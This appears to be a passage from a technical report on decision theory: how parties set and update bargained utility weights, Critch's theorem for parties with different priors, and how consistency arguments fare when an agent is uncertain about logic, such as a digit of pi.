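Harsanyi assumed that the group already had expected-utility preferences, whereas Nisan assumes only that the person would not want to pass up a gain in one of her values that involves no loss in the others. Nisan regards this as a better reason to become a maximiser than the older theorems provide, since those describe people who already obey the axioms and give other people little reason to obey them.

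Suppose one landowner has both Ann's aim and Ben's. She likes vines and sheep, and she habitually gives half her land to each. Before the survey, she can expect 1.25 of each value from this habit. She could expect 2 of each by adopting weights of 1:1, so she has a strong reason to change. If she instead reads Nisan's post after the surveyor has reported chalk, her equal split is worth 2 in vines and 0.5 in sheep. This split is now Pareto optimal, because she cannot get more of one value without losing some of the other. The theorem therefore no longer gives her a reason to change.

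Wei Dai and others raised this problem in the comments, and Nisan added a note to the post accepting that the answer depends on the person's beliefs. A policy that looks Pareto optimal today may not have looked so yesterday, and Nisan wrote that it is not clear whether to use one's present or past beliefs. One commenter concluded that if we do not know which beliefs to use, we can hardly tell someone to adopt either set of weights.

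Dai also denied that a rule whose results are always Pareto optimal must maximise a single weighted sum. Nash's rule always picks a Pareto optimal agreement, but the weights that fit its choice differ from one set of options to the next, as they do between chalk and clay. New options can therefore change the weights, just as new facts can. Another commenter imagined two friends who pool their money for a lottery ticket with exotic animals as prizes. One of them is a strong bargainer because he hardly cares whether they buy a ticket, but he loses that strength when someone offers a ticket for an ibis, which he desperately wants.

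One reply was that the difference disappears if the parties have a prior over the sets of options they might face. They can then treat the choice of a rule as one large decision, and the Pareto optimal choices in that decision correspond to fixed weights. Dai answered that a different prior would lead to different weights, so no single weighted sum can reproduce Nash's rule as a general method. He also questioned the purpose of the weights, since finding them requires drawing the frontier, applying Nash's rule, and measuring the slope at the agreement, and applying the rule already shows what to do.

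Dai is right about small problems, and Ann and Ben don't need weights once they have written a contract with two clauses. If they owned a thousand plots with different soils, they could avoid writing most of the contract by instructing an agent to give each plot to whoever values it more. The agent would need only the ratio 1:1, a rule for ties, and an order to ignore later requests to change either.

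## Bargained weights since 2008: parties who believe different things

Ann and Ben agreed about the odds of chalk and clay, so they could use one pair of weights before and after the survey. If they had disagreed, each would also have wanted to bet on the soil, and their best joint plan would have had to settle the bet.

### Two agents and a safe

Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, considers two artificial agents that might merge by handing everything they own to a new agent, which maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. In the first example, one agent wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if its favourite object fills at least 60% of the universe and 0 otherwise, so only one can succeed. A merged agent that maximises the unweighted sum will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. If the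 odds are known in advance, the agent with the goal less likely to succeed will refuse to merge.

Both agents might accept a new agent that gave each goal an even chance. But that new agent, like the parent with one car and two children, would prefer a coin toss to either of its results, which no expected-utility maximiser does. The original two can avoid this by tossing the coin first and then building an agent that pursues the winner's goal.

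A coin toss does not help in Dai's second example, where the agents want the same thing but have different priors. They find a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each agent values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is. If they stay separate, each will try its own guess, which it values at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If they merge into an agent that averages their priors, that agent will give each guess a probability of 0.45. An attempt is then worth only 1.35, so the merged agent will keep both dollars. The original agents can predict this, so they refuse to merge.

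No other shared belief would satisfy both agents. Suppose each agent's dollar can pay only for its own guess, and each agent keeps whatever its guess wins. The merged agent will pay for a guess only if it thinks the guess is at least two-thirds likely to be right, and it cannot believe this of two different combinations at once. Changing the weights makes no difference, because an agent's weight multiplies both the contents it might win and the dollar it might save. So at least one dollar stays unspent, and its former owner gets 2 when it expected 2.7.

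Dai concluded that two agents who are rational by the standard theory may be willing to merge only into an agent that is not, because the theory was made for individuals and a merged agent has to represent a group. One repair is to calculate each party's expected utility from that party's own beliefs, then take the weighted sum. The merged agent then values both guesses at 2.7 and tries both, although it has no single opinion about the combination. This works for the safe, but it fails when the merged agent learns something before it acts.

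### Critch's theorem

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives such a case. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake on red and Bob the whole cake on green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

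A robot that looks at the cake and then applies fixed weights cannot carry out this second policy. If Alice has between one third and two thirds of the total weight, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour. If she has more than two thirds, she always gets the whole cake, and if she has less than one third, Bob always does. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot could break the tie by colour, but one of the owners would still expect at most 20.

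Critch's theorem states how the weights must change. It applies to policies that specify what the robot does after every possible series of observations, and it assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from each other's opinions. For a single observation, the derivation takes three steps.

1. Plot each party's expected utility, by its own beliefs, on one axis of a graph. As with shared beliefs, the available points form a convex region, so a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some non-negative weights, it maximises

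 w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂],

 where E₁ is an expectation by the first party's beliefs and E₂ is one by the second's. (Critch counts a policy as Pareto optimal if no other is better for both parties, which is slightly weaker than the usual definition.)

2. Let P₁(o) and P₂(o) be the probabilities that the parties give in advance to the observation o. Each party's expected utility is an average over the possible observations, so the weighted total is

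 the sum over o of w₁P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ given o] + w₂P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ given o].

3. What the robot does after o affects only the term for o. The best policy therefore makes each term as large as possible separately, which means that after o the robot maximises a weighted sum with weights w₁P₁(o) and w₂P₂(o).

Each party's weight is thus its starting weight times the probability it gave to what the robot has seen. The probabilities take the robot's own actions as given, so no party gains weight by predicting what the robot will do. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees a red cake, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's becomes 9:1, and the robot gives Alice the whole cake.

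For an example with less extreme disagreement, suppose Ann and Ben start with equal weights and have to decide who gets the boat for the last week of August. The week is worth 10 to Ann and 20 to Ben. The local football team plays on Saturday. Ann gives it a 0.9 chance of winning, and Ben gives it 0.3.

| | Ann's weight | Ben's weight | Ratio | Weighted value of the boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team wins | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 3:1 | Ann 4.5, Ben 3 |
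| The team does not win | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 1:7 | Ann 0.5, Ben 7 |

Ann gets the boat if the team wins, and Ben gets it otherwise. By their own beliefs, Ann expects 0.9 × 10 = 9 and Ben expects 0.7 × 20 = 14. If they had tossed a coin for the boat, they would have expected only 5 and 10.

The policy stays the same when the weights change. Ann and Ben choose it before the match, and it already includes the change to 3:1. If they forgot the policy after a win and worked out the best one using only their current weights and beliefs, they would arrive at the same policy. A second match would change the weights again, starting from 3:1. If Ann gave the second result a probability of 0.2 and Ben gave it 0.8, the new ratio would be 3 × 0.2 to 1 × 0.8, or 3:4.

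Ann and Ben became inconsistent in the soil survey because they changed their weights, but here they would become inconsistent if they kept them. If they went back to 1:1 after the team won, Ben would get the boat because 20 is more than 10, and they would have abandoned a plan that both of them preferred. The cases differ because the weights depend on how much each can still gain when Ann and Ben apply Nash's rule afresh, whereas under Critch's rule they depend only on the probabilities that each party gave in advance.

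Critch's own proof makes the consistency easier to see by adding a biased coin toss before anything else happens. With probability w₁ the coin selects the first party, in which case the world works as that party believes and only that party's utility counts. Otherwise it selects the second party, and the same holds for that party. The weighted total is then the expected utility of a single agent who has not seen the coin. This agent conditions on its observations, and its probabilities for the two sides of the coin are the shifting weights, rescaled to add up to one. An expected-utility maximiser who conditions is dynamically consistent, so the joint policy is too.

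If the parties agree about the odds, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio never changes. Harsanyi's fixed weights are therefore the special case in which the parties share the same beliefs.

The coin is an odd fiction because it ties facts about the world to facts about what is worth wanting. Critch suggests that some people may reason this way without noticing. If a person is torn between several outlooks, each with its own values and beliefs about the world, an observation that supports one outlook's beliefs will also give more weight to its values. This might feel to her like discovering the answer to a moral question.

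The third step of the derivation fails if the robot's action after one observation affects what happens after another, as in Omega's game. Critch acknowledges this limit and says the model does not suit a machine that others can copy or simulate. The theorem does not determine the starting weights. A policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto optimal, so the parties still have to bargain, and each will compare any offer with what it could get alone.

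### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, restate the theorem and apply it to a simulated robot with two owners. The robot moves around a grid that represents a frozen lake. One owner, the optimist, wants it to reach a certain square and believes every move succeeds. The other, the sceptic, wants it to reach a different square and believes one move in five fails and takes the robot to an unintended neighbouring square.

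In the first trial, every move succeeded. The robot set off towards the sceptic's square, but after eight moves it turned towards the optimist's. The optimist had given those eight successes a probability of 1 and the sceptic 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the optimist's weight had grown about sixfold relative to the sceptic's. In the second trial, the lake was slippery and the first move failed. The optimist had considered this impossible, so the optimist's weight fell to zero and the robot went to the sceptic's square.

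No later run of successes could have restored that weight. If the optimist had allowed for a 1% chance of slipping, the first slip would have cut the optimist's relative weight to a twentieth, and about fourteen successful moves would have restored it. Parties to such an agreement therefore have a strong reason not to treat anything as impossible.

Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing owner's expected reward at each point, because an owner who expects little more from the robot may be tempted to end the cooperation. They ran 100 simulations from each point under the losing owner's beliefs. The sceptic's expected reward stayed high until the robot turned, and then fell sharply. The optimist could see after a single slip that the robot would never reach the right square.

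The trials confirm that the program follows the theorem, but they cannot show whether real owners would accept such a robot. NIPS accepted *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and published the referees' reports. One referee asked for tests in which the robot cannot see its whole situation. Another doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair agreement to a Pareto optimal one that favours the other side.

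### Partners who cannot talk

Parties may also disagree because each has learned something about its own situation. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, studies an extreme case in which the parties can never communicate. The argument starts with a game devised by Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty people receive the same letter and each can either send $2 to every other player or take $5. If all of them send money, each gets 19 × $2 = $38, and if all of them take the $5, each gets $5. They cannot confer, but the letter tells them that they think alike. Oesterheld argues that each should send the money, because her own choice is evidence of what the others will choose.

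Oesterheld then applies this reasoning to civilisations with different aims in distant parts of a very large universe. Each can sometimes do a lot for another's aims while setting its own back only a little. Oesterheld argues that to get the full benefit, they should all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a report first written in 2018, proves that the weighted sum must be the same for everyone. The proof assumes that each party's utility adds up separate contributions from all the parties, and that the range of results each party can produce has a smooth edge. Suppose Ann counts both utilities equally when she acts, while Ben counts his own three times as much as hers, and each has already done the best they can by their own weights. Ann could still make a small change that lowers her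 utility by 2 and raises Ben's by 2, without changing her weighted sum. Ben could make one that raises Ann's utility by 3 and lowers his by 1, without changing his. If both make their changes, each of them gains 1, so their original choices were not Pareto optimal.

Even when parties use the same weights, they may break ties differently if they cannot talk. In one of Treutlein's examples, each of two parties can produce any pair of utilities that adds up to 1. Without a deal, each gets 0, and Nash's solution gives each 1. But if the first party produces 2 for itself and −1 for the second, while the second produces 0.5 for each, the totals are 2.5 and −0.5. This outcome is still Pareto optimal, but the second party is worse off than it would have been without a deal.

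Oesterheld suggested setting the weights by scaling each utility according to its variance, a measure of how widely it ranges over the possible outcomes. Treutlein constructs a game in which this method takes one party's utility from 0 to −1 and the other's from 0 to 3, so the first party would do better to stay out. Treutlein therefore prefers to pick the outcome with a bargaining rule and derive the weights from that outcome. Because the parties can't negotiate, they must all arrive at the same rule independently, and Treutlein thinks Nash's is a good candidate.

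In the full model, the parties are also uncertain about one another. Each party has a type, made up of its values and circumstances. The parties start with a common prior over types, and each then learns its own. Suppose every civilisation wants either paperclips or staples, and the two kinds are equally likely, but after learning its own type, each believes that three quarters of the others are like itself. A staple maker then thinks that only a quarter of the others are paperclip makers, so what paperclip makers do for staples counts for only a quarter in its expected utility. If the two types have equal weights in the common sum, a paperclip maker should value paperclips and staples in the ratio 3:1. This is Critch's rule again, with a party's own type as the observation.

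The disagreement greatly reduces what they can gain from each other. Suppose each civilisation has one unit of resources, and the value of spending on a goal is the square root of the amount spent. If there are many civilisations, each can ignore what it produces for itself. With weights of 3:1, each spends a tenth of its resources on the other kind's goal and expects to gain about 5% compared with no cooperation. If each had believed that half the others were of the other kind, they would have split their resources equally and gained 41%. Treutlein finds that in models of this sort the gains shrink roughly with the square of a party's belief in the other type, because the party gives less and expects less in return. They shrink more slowly if value grows with the logarithm of resources.

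The civilisations could instead fix their weights from the common prior, as if they had not yet learned their own types. Both goals would then count equally everywhere, and each civilisation would spend half its resources on each. Such weights are updateless, and Oesterheld argues in general for making decisions updatelessly. Both goals gain 41% under the prior, but a paperclip maker that knows its type expects the equal split to be worth about 6% less than no cooperation.

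Treutlein judges the compromise by the beliefs parties hold after learning their types, to allow for parties who disagree. Treutlein adds that even an updateless party has no reason to take part unless it has some prior under which the deal benefits it. The model assumes that the parties commit once and do not revise the compromise when they discover new facts about their situation, so it does not settle what they should do if they learn more later.

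### Regretting a lost bet

Suppose Alice and Bob's cake turns out to be green. Alice gets nothing, and in any later decision her weight is a ninth of Bob's. She may well wish they had told the robot to cut the cake in half.

The usual reply is that she accepted the bet based on her own beliefs, which led her to expect 27 from it and 20 from an equal split. She would have objected to a robot that refused to make the bet. She also has nothing to regret in Hammond's sense, just as the market organiser has nothing to regret when it rains after a forecast of fair weather.

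Unlike the organiser, Alice and Bob each had a partner who expected them to lose. Each signed because they thought the other was making a mistake, and they cannot both have been right. A bystander who thinks red and green equally likely would value the bet at 15 for each of them, less than the 20 each would get from an equal split. The defence that both parties agreed is also weaker if one of them knew more. Critch accepts that if Alice knows Bob has seen evidence she has not, she should learn from his opinion, and might give up some of her weight in return for his information. The theorem applies only to disagreement that remains afterwards.

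Alice also has less reason to cooperate once she has lost. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) compare the robot to someone arbitrating a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. They think contracts that settle bets openly could make negotiations more successful, as long as the parties still honour them afterwards. An arbitrator who holds the stakes can pay the winner, but Alice may be able to switch the robot off, so the agreement, like the contract about the land, needs some way to bind the loser.

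### A prior for each party

Critch's rule requires the probability that each party assigned to an observation before it happened. One of the NIPS referees objected that people may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs so precisely.

They may also lie about their beliefs. Suppose Ann and Ben have equal weights and both think there is an even chance of sun next weekend. The boat is worth 6 to Ann and 8 to Ben if it is sunny, and 1 to Ann and 2 to Ben if it rains. If both are honest, Ben gets the boat in either case. But if Ann claims to be 90% sure of sun, she gets the boat on a sunny day, because her weighted value is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and Ben's is 0.5 × 8 = 4. She loses nothing by lying, because she would not have had the boat in the rain anyway. Her case goes against another referee's view that parties would have good reason to supply an accurate model, since accurate predictions increase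 their weight. Critch lists getting parties to report honestly as an unsolved problem.

Each party's probabilities also have to be coherent. If Ann gave probability 0.9 to the football team winning and 0.3 to it not winning, her weight would be 0.45 after a win and 0.15 otherwise. She would have gained weight if the team didn't win without giving any up if it did. If every party gave probability zero to what the robot saw, all the weights are zero and the robot may do anything, as Critch and Russell note.

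Finally, the parties must update by conditioning, because the robot uses conditioning to compute what each party can expect after an observation. A party that meets all these requirements gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so the rule would leave everyone's weight unchanged if a computer printed a distant digit of pi.

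## Logical learning since 1967: where the decision tree fails

People who are not logically omniscient can bet on a distant digit of pi, so we can ask whether they should stick to their plans when they learn more about it. Suppose a friend of Clara's has computed such a digit. Clara cannot compute it herself and gives each possible digit a probability of one tenth. The friend will tell her only whether the digit is high (5 or more) or low (4 or less). Clara can then pay 5 for a ticket that pays 10 if the digit is odd, or decline.

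Her tree starts with a node for the hint. Each hint leads to a decision node, and each choice leads to a node with a branch for every digit still possible.

| Hint | Digits still open | Chance of an odd digit | Value of the ticket | Gain from buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3/5 | 6 | 1 |
| Low | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2/5 | 4 | −1 |

Clara plans to buy after a high hint and decline after a low one, which is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to her. When the hint comes, she conditions on it and follows her plan, like the market organiser. But if the digit is 8, the other nine digits in her tree contradict the definition of pi.

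Several assumptions of the consistency theorems still hold. Nobody predicts Clara's choice, the digit does not depend on it, and money is worth as much to her after the hint as before. Other assumptions fail. Where no source is cited, the explanation of how they fail is this report's own.

### Contradictory branches

The proofs require every branch to end in a definite consequence. If the digit is 8, "the digit is 7" is a contradiction, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. So one can prove both that the ticket pays 10 if the digit is 7 and that it pays nothing in that case. To compare two plans f and g, Clara has to add up P(s) × [u(f(s)) − u(g(s))] over the states s. When s is "the digit is 7", logic does not determine what f(s) is, so she cannot calculate the sum.

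A logically omniscient agent would assign probability zero to the nine wrong digits. Hammond excludes branches with probability zero, so this agent's tree contains only the branch where the digit is 8, and the agent learns nothing from the hint. To derive independence, Hammond compares lotteries L and M in a tree where chance might lead to N instead. No such tree can be built from the digit, because it could only have been 8.

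Clara can avoid the problem by reading the payoff off the ticket. The ticket pays 10 for an odd digit, and 7 is odd, so she writes 10 at the end of that branch and reasons no further. This is harder if the payoff depends on a long formula that involves other facts about pi. Two ways of calculating the payoff for the digit 7 might then give different answers, and she would have to decide which steps to trust.

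### Beliefs that do not fit together

Suppose a certain long sum is odd exactly when Clara's digit is odd, but she has not noticed. Before the hint, she gives probability 0.5 to the digit being odd and 0.4 to the sum being odd. Someone who knows the connection sells her a ticket on the digit for 4.90 and buys a matching ticket on the sum from her for 4.10. She is glad to make both trades, but the payouts cancel, so she loses 0.80 whatever the digit is. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, where the agent finds each bet acceptable but is certain to lose money on them together.

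Hammond's third axiom requires an agent to treat two decision trees alike if they offer the same results. Clara cannot follow it here, because she does not know that the two tickets always pay the same. She also cannot rely on the expected-utility formula, because it gives her different values for the same bet under different descriptions.

*Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, a forum post, derives expected utility from a game in which a bookie offers an agent trades and then tests propositions to settle the bets. If the agent gives a tautology (a sentence that is true because of its logical form) a probability below 1, it will swap a $1 ticket on it for slightly less than $1. The bookie then tests the tautology, "which will certainly come true", and the agent would have done better to keep the ticket.

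The post also proves that if A and B are mutually exclusive, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, because a ticket on "A or B" pays the same as separate tickets on A and on B. Both proofs assume that a test can have only logically possible outcomes, so losses count against an agent even if it had no way to foresee them. The post does not cover agents with limited processing power, although covering them is the eventual aim.

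### Worlds that a person has not ruled out

Hacking proposed a theory with weaker requirements in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967). Dogramaci's restatement in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (2018) is that you have to give a logical truth probability 1 only if you know it is one, and have to add the probabilities of two propositions only if you know that they exclude each other. On this view, Clara's two opinions about the digit and the sum are not irrational, because the bookie beat her by using a theorem she didn't know. She would be at fault only if someone who knew no more than she did could make her lose.

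*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) builds on this idea. A world is personally possible for someone if she has not ruled it out by observation, reasoning or any other mental process. It may break the laws of logic, but it must make every proposition she has an opinion about either true or false. Clara has ten such worlds before the hint and five after it.

Pettigrew's norm for a single moment, Personal Probabilism, requires a person's probability for each proposition to be a weighted average of its truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) at her personally possible worlds, with the same weights for every proposition. In Pettigrew's example, someone has opinions about three sentences, A, B and C. C is in fact "A or B", but she hasn't looked closely enough to notice. All eight combinations of true and false are therefore possible for her, and the norm allows any probabilities,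 even a lower one for C than for A. Once she notices, her probability for C must be at least as high as her probability for A and her probability for B, and no higher than the sum of the two. If she then learns that A and B cannot both be true, it must equal that sum.

His norm for learning is superconditionalization. The person finds weights for her worlds that produce her present probabilities, drops the worlds that the new fact rules out, and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. Suppose she knows that C is "A or B" and gives A, B and C the probabilities 1/4, 2/3 and 3/4. She then learns that A and B are not both true.

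| World | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 2/12 | 0 |
| Only A true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| Only B true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Neither true | 3/12 | 3/10 |

Her new probabilities for A, B and C are 1/10, 6/10 and 7/10. If she already had an opinion about the proposition she learns, the rule is ordinary conditioning. It also covers news she had no sentence for, such as the meaning of C. Pettigrew proves that anyone who plans to learn in any other way is open to a Dutch book. Some of its bets are placed before the news and some after, and together they lose her money at every world she considers possible.

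### When the theorems return

The consistency results hold again if a person can list her personally possible worlds in advance. The author's own derivation assumes that the list is finite, that each world has a positive weight, and that the weights add up to one. It also assumes that each plan has a single payoff at each world and that each possible piece of news picks out a set of worlds. The calculation that made an expected-utility maximiser consistent then works with these weights as the probabilities. If two plans have the same payoff at every world that the news rules out, those worlds cancel from the comparison, so she ranks the plans the same way before and after the news. The calculation does not require the worlds to obey logic. The short proof of the sure-thing principle also works if we replace the colour of a ball with the value of a digit. By this standard, Clara has no better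 excuse than the market organiser for dropping her plan.

She does need weights for her worlds, and probabilities for a few sentences may not determine them. Suppose she gives A, B and C a probability of 1/2 each and has not noticed that C means "A or B". She may give half her weight to the world where all three are true and half to the world where all three are false. When she notices what C means, both worlds remain possible and her probabilities stay the same. She might instead give half her weight to a world where A and C are true and B is false, and half to a world where only B is true. The second world conflicts with the meaning of C, so she ends up certain of A. Both ways of learning satisfy Pettigrew's norm. If she has not chosen between them in advance, she has no definite plan to be consistent with.

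She may also rule out the actual world by mistake, and Pettigrew's argument counts losses only at the worlds she still considers possible. *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization* (Staffel and De Bona, 2023) shows why this matters. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.8 to E and 0.4 to "E and X". Conditioning on E would give X probability 0.5, but she plans to give it 0.4. The usual Dutch book costs her 0.08 if E is true. If she becomes certain of E when it is false, she loses 0.68 on the same bets if X is true but wins 0.32 if X is false.

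Staffel and De Bona close this gap by requiring a person's present probabilities to be an average of the ones she might later have. Anyone who violates this requirement can be made to lose at every world, including those she has wrongly ruled out. If she will also be certain of whatever she thinks she has learned, the requirement implies superconditionalization.

The stronger argument also applies to mistakes in arithmetic. In one of their examples, Bob wants to hang a swing from a tree, miscalculates the load, and so becomes certain that the swing is safe. Under the norm, he should update on this result, and he then builds the swing. One can defend the norm by saying it covers only what he should conclude from his calculation, and that we can still criticise the calculation. The same is true of dynamic consistency in general, since a person can faithfully follow a plan based on a faulty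 proof.

### Is anything still irrational?

Once contradictory worlds are allowed, a person may be able to excuse any set of beliefs by claiming that more things are possible. Dogramaci makes this objection to a theory by the philosopher Robbie Williams, in which the possible worlds are those the person thinks might be actual. Suppose a woman gives rain a probability of one half, snow one half, and "rain or snow" three quarters. If she thinks it cannot both rain and snow, she seems to have added wrongly, but we can always say instead that she thinks it might do both. If this excuse is always available, nobody can violate the theory.

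Pettigrew thinks this argument moves too quickly from "for every proposition, somebody may doubt it" to "for every proposition, everybody may doubt it". He has taught logic for years and has proved some formulas many times, so he has ruled out every world where they are false. If a lapse left him only half sure of one of them, he would violate Personal Probabilism. His reply assumes that we can tell what a person has ruled out without looking at her probabilities. A written proof would be good evidence that she has ruled something out, but a vague feeling that it is impossible would not.

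Dogramaci's own solution, like Hacking's, depends on what people know, but with two changes. The rules apply to anything a person is in a position to know, so she cannot escape them by refusing to believe it. They apply only to questions that she has considered or ought to consider. In an example Dogramaci takes from the philosopher David Christensen, Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger and that she is near one, but she is not confident that she is in danger. She is irrational because the conclusion follows in one short step and she ought to be interested in it. She has no duty to work out remote theorems that do not concern her.

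In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring also find Hacking's theory too weak, because it doesn't require a person to notice even the most obvious inconsistency. Strengthening it by requiring every possible world to respect the easy inferences would make the person logically omniscient again. Suppose B follows from A by a chain of easy steps. A world where A is true and B is not must break an easy rule somewhere along the chain, so a world that respects all the easy inferences also respects all the hard ones.

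They avoid this by modelling what a person can work out from her current beliefs. Her reasoning consists of steps that each apply one rule from a fixed set, and she can take at most n steps. For instance, getting from "(A and B) and (A and B)" to A takes two steps, because she has to split a conjunction twice. Skipper and Bjerring prove three results about such a person:

- If B follows from A within n steps and she gives A probability x, she can reach a probability of at least x for B.
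- If she can prove A from nothing within n steps, she can become certain of A.
- If B follows from A within n steps, she can become certain of B conditional on A.

The usual formula for conditioning divides the probability of "A and B" by the probability of B. This doesn't work in this model because "A and B" can be false at an impossible world even when A and B are each true there. Skipper and Bjerring therefore count the worlds where A and B are each true, whether or not "A and B" is true there.

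Skipper and Bjerring's theorems describe what someone can infer, and critics have complained that the theorems do not cover what she should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that nobody should draw every conclusion they can, because most would be useless.

The model also allows a person to change her plans without any outside news. Suppose Clara gives A probability 0.7 and B 0.5, and has not noticed that B follows from A in three steps. Someone who has seen the proof pays her 6 for a ticket that pays out 10 if B is true. She then works through the steps and raises her probability for B to at least 0.7, so she willingly buys the ticket back for 6.90, losing 0.90. If her decision tree had included the possibility of finding a proof, her initial probability for B would have had to allow for it. The tree left that possibility out, so the theorems showing that an agent keeps to her plan do not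 apply to her.

### Possibilities that nobody listed

The digits from 0 to 9 are easy to list, but a mathematician working on an open problem cannot list every lemma she might prove, because thinking of the right lemma is often most of the work. Conditioning requires a probability for each piece of news before it arrives, and Good's theorem on free information sums over every piece of news that might arrive, so neither can be applied to an idea she has not had yet.

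In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, called reverse Bayesianism. Conditioning removes possibilities and keeps the ratios between the probabilities of those that remain. Their rule keeps the ratios between the existing probabilities when possibilities are added. If someone gave two possibilities 0.6 and 0.4, then thinks of a third and gives it 0.1, the first two become 0.54 and 0.36. The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. If two plans have the same result in all the new cases, a person who follows the rule ranks them as she did before, because the probabilities of the cases where they differ all shrink by the same factor.

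A mathematical example, the author's own, shows that the rule depends on how we describe the old possibilities. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A student gives probability 0.9 to a proof existing and 0.1 to a counterexample existing. She then learns that a statement can be true without being provable from the usual axioms, and gives this possibility 0.1. If she keeps the old 9:1 ratio, a proof now has probability 0.81 and a counterexample 0.09. But she was confident in the conjecture because computers had checked a vast number of cases, and she has learned nothing that makes a counterexample less likely. It seems more sensible to leave the counterexample at 0.1 and lower the proof to 0.8.

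A defender of the rule can say that the agent's old possibilities were really "true" and "false", and that she has now split "true" into two parts. The rule then gives the sensible answer, but she has to know which description is right before she can apply it.

### When a calculation is worth its cost

The theorems assume that thinking takes no resources. Savage worried about someone who would have to compute a digit of pi when the computation would cost more than the prize, and Pettigrew follows Hacking in using Good's theorem to handle such cases. If a person expects working something out to improve her later choices by enough to justify the resources it takes, she should do it, and we can fairly criticise her if she does not.

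Suppose Clara gets no hint but can compute the digit herself. If she doesn't compute it, the ticket is worth its price to her, so she expects to gain nothing. If she does, she buys only when the digit is odd, and expects to gain 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. She should therefore do the calculation if it costs her less than 2.5.

This standard is stricter for a logic teacher than for a first-year student, because the same proof takes the teacher less effort. An agent that could reason without any effort would have to learn every logical truth that might affect its decisions, though it could still have good reason not to pay for a weather forecast. Pettigrew holds that when a person's probabilities are compatible with several sets of weights for her worlds, she is definitely required to do the calculation only if it is worth the effort under every set.

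However, estimating whether a calculation is worthwhile is itself a calculation that takes effort. If Clara must first decide whether to make that estimate, she needs another estimate, and so on. At some point she has to start calculating without having worked out whether she should.

The effort of thinking also undermines Hammond's third axiom, under which choosing a complete plan at the start must give the same outcome as choosing one step at a time. Suppose Clara will get the hint after all, and that working out what to do after each hint reduces her gain by 0.3. A complete plan has to cover both hints, so it reduces her gain by 0.6, more than the 0.5 she would gain. If she waits, she only has to think about the hint she gets and can expect 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so she does better without a complete plan. Backward induction has the same drawback, since it requires her to work out what to do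 at every decision node, including those she will never reach.

If we add these costs to the consequences in her tree, planning early and planning late no longer count as offering the same results. The axiom then applies to far fewer pairs of trees, and a proof that relies on a pair it no longer covers would fail.

### When a digit decides the bargain

The same ideas apply to bargained weights. The calculations from here on are the author's own. Suppose a will leaves Ann and Ben the chalk plot of game A if a distant digit of pi is odd, and the clay plot of game B if it is even. Neither can compute the digit, and each thinks odd and even are equally likely.

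The figures are the same as in the soil survey, so with weights of 1:1 the best contract still gives Ann all the chalk and Ben all the clay, and each expects 2. Ann and Ben each gave the actual result a probability of one half, so when the executor announces the digit, Critch's rule multiplies both weights by one half and the ratio stays at 1:1. Ann and Ben must have listed both results in advance for this calculation, but it does not matter that one result is contradictory.

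If the digit is odd, Ben can say that he never had a chance of getting any land. Ann could have said the same if the digit had been even. Since neither knew when they signed which of them would have this complaint, it gave neither a reason to ask for different terms. Ben may still think that he should not be held to his old beliefs, but he could say the same after losing a coin toss.

The contract can fail if one of them can compute the digit. Suppose Ann already has. If it is odd, the contract gives her 4, so she signs. If it is even, the contract gives her nothing, so she refuses and waits for a fresh bargain, which gives her 0.5. If Ben knows she has computed it, he can infer from her willingness to sign that the digit is odd. He then refuses, because he would get nothing from the contract and 0.5 from a fresh bargain.

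| Averaged over odd and even | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Neither can compute the digit, and both sign | 2 | 2 |
| Ann has computed it, and Ben signs whenever she is willing | 2.25 | 1 |
| Ann has computed it, and Ben refuses | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Equal weights still give the largest total, but they no longer give both parties a reason to accept them. If Ben found out that Ann had done the calculation, he would refuse to sign, and she would get 1.25 instead of 2.

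A similar problem arises with the soil if Ann sends a surveyor in secret. But Ben might notice a surveyor on the land, whereas he can hardly tell whether Ann has done a calculation at home. If he assigns probability q to her having done it, signing whenever she is willing is worth 2 − q to him, and refusing is worth 1.25. He should therefore sign unless he thinks it more than 75% likely that she knows the digit.

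### Losing influence for doubting a theorem

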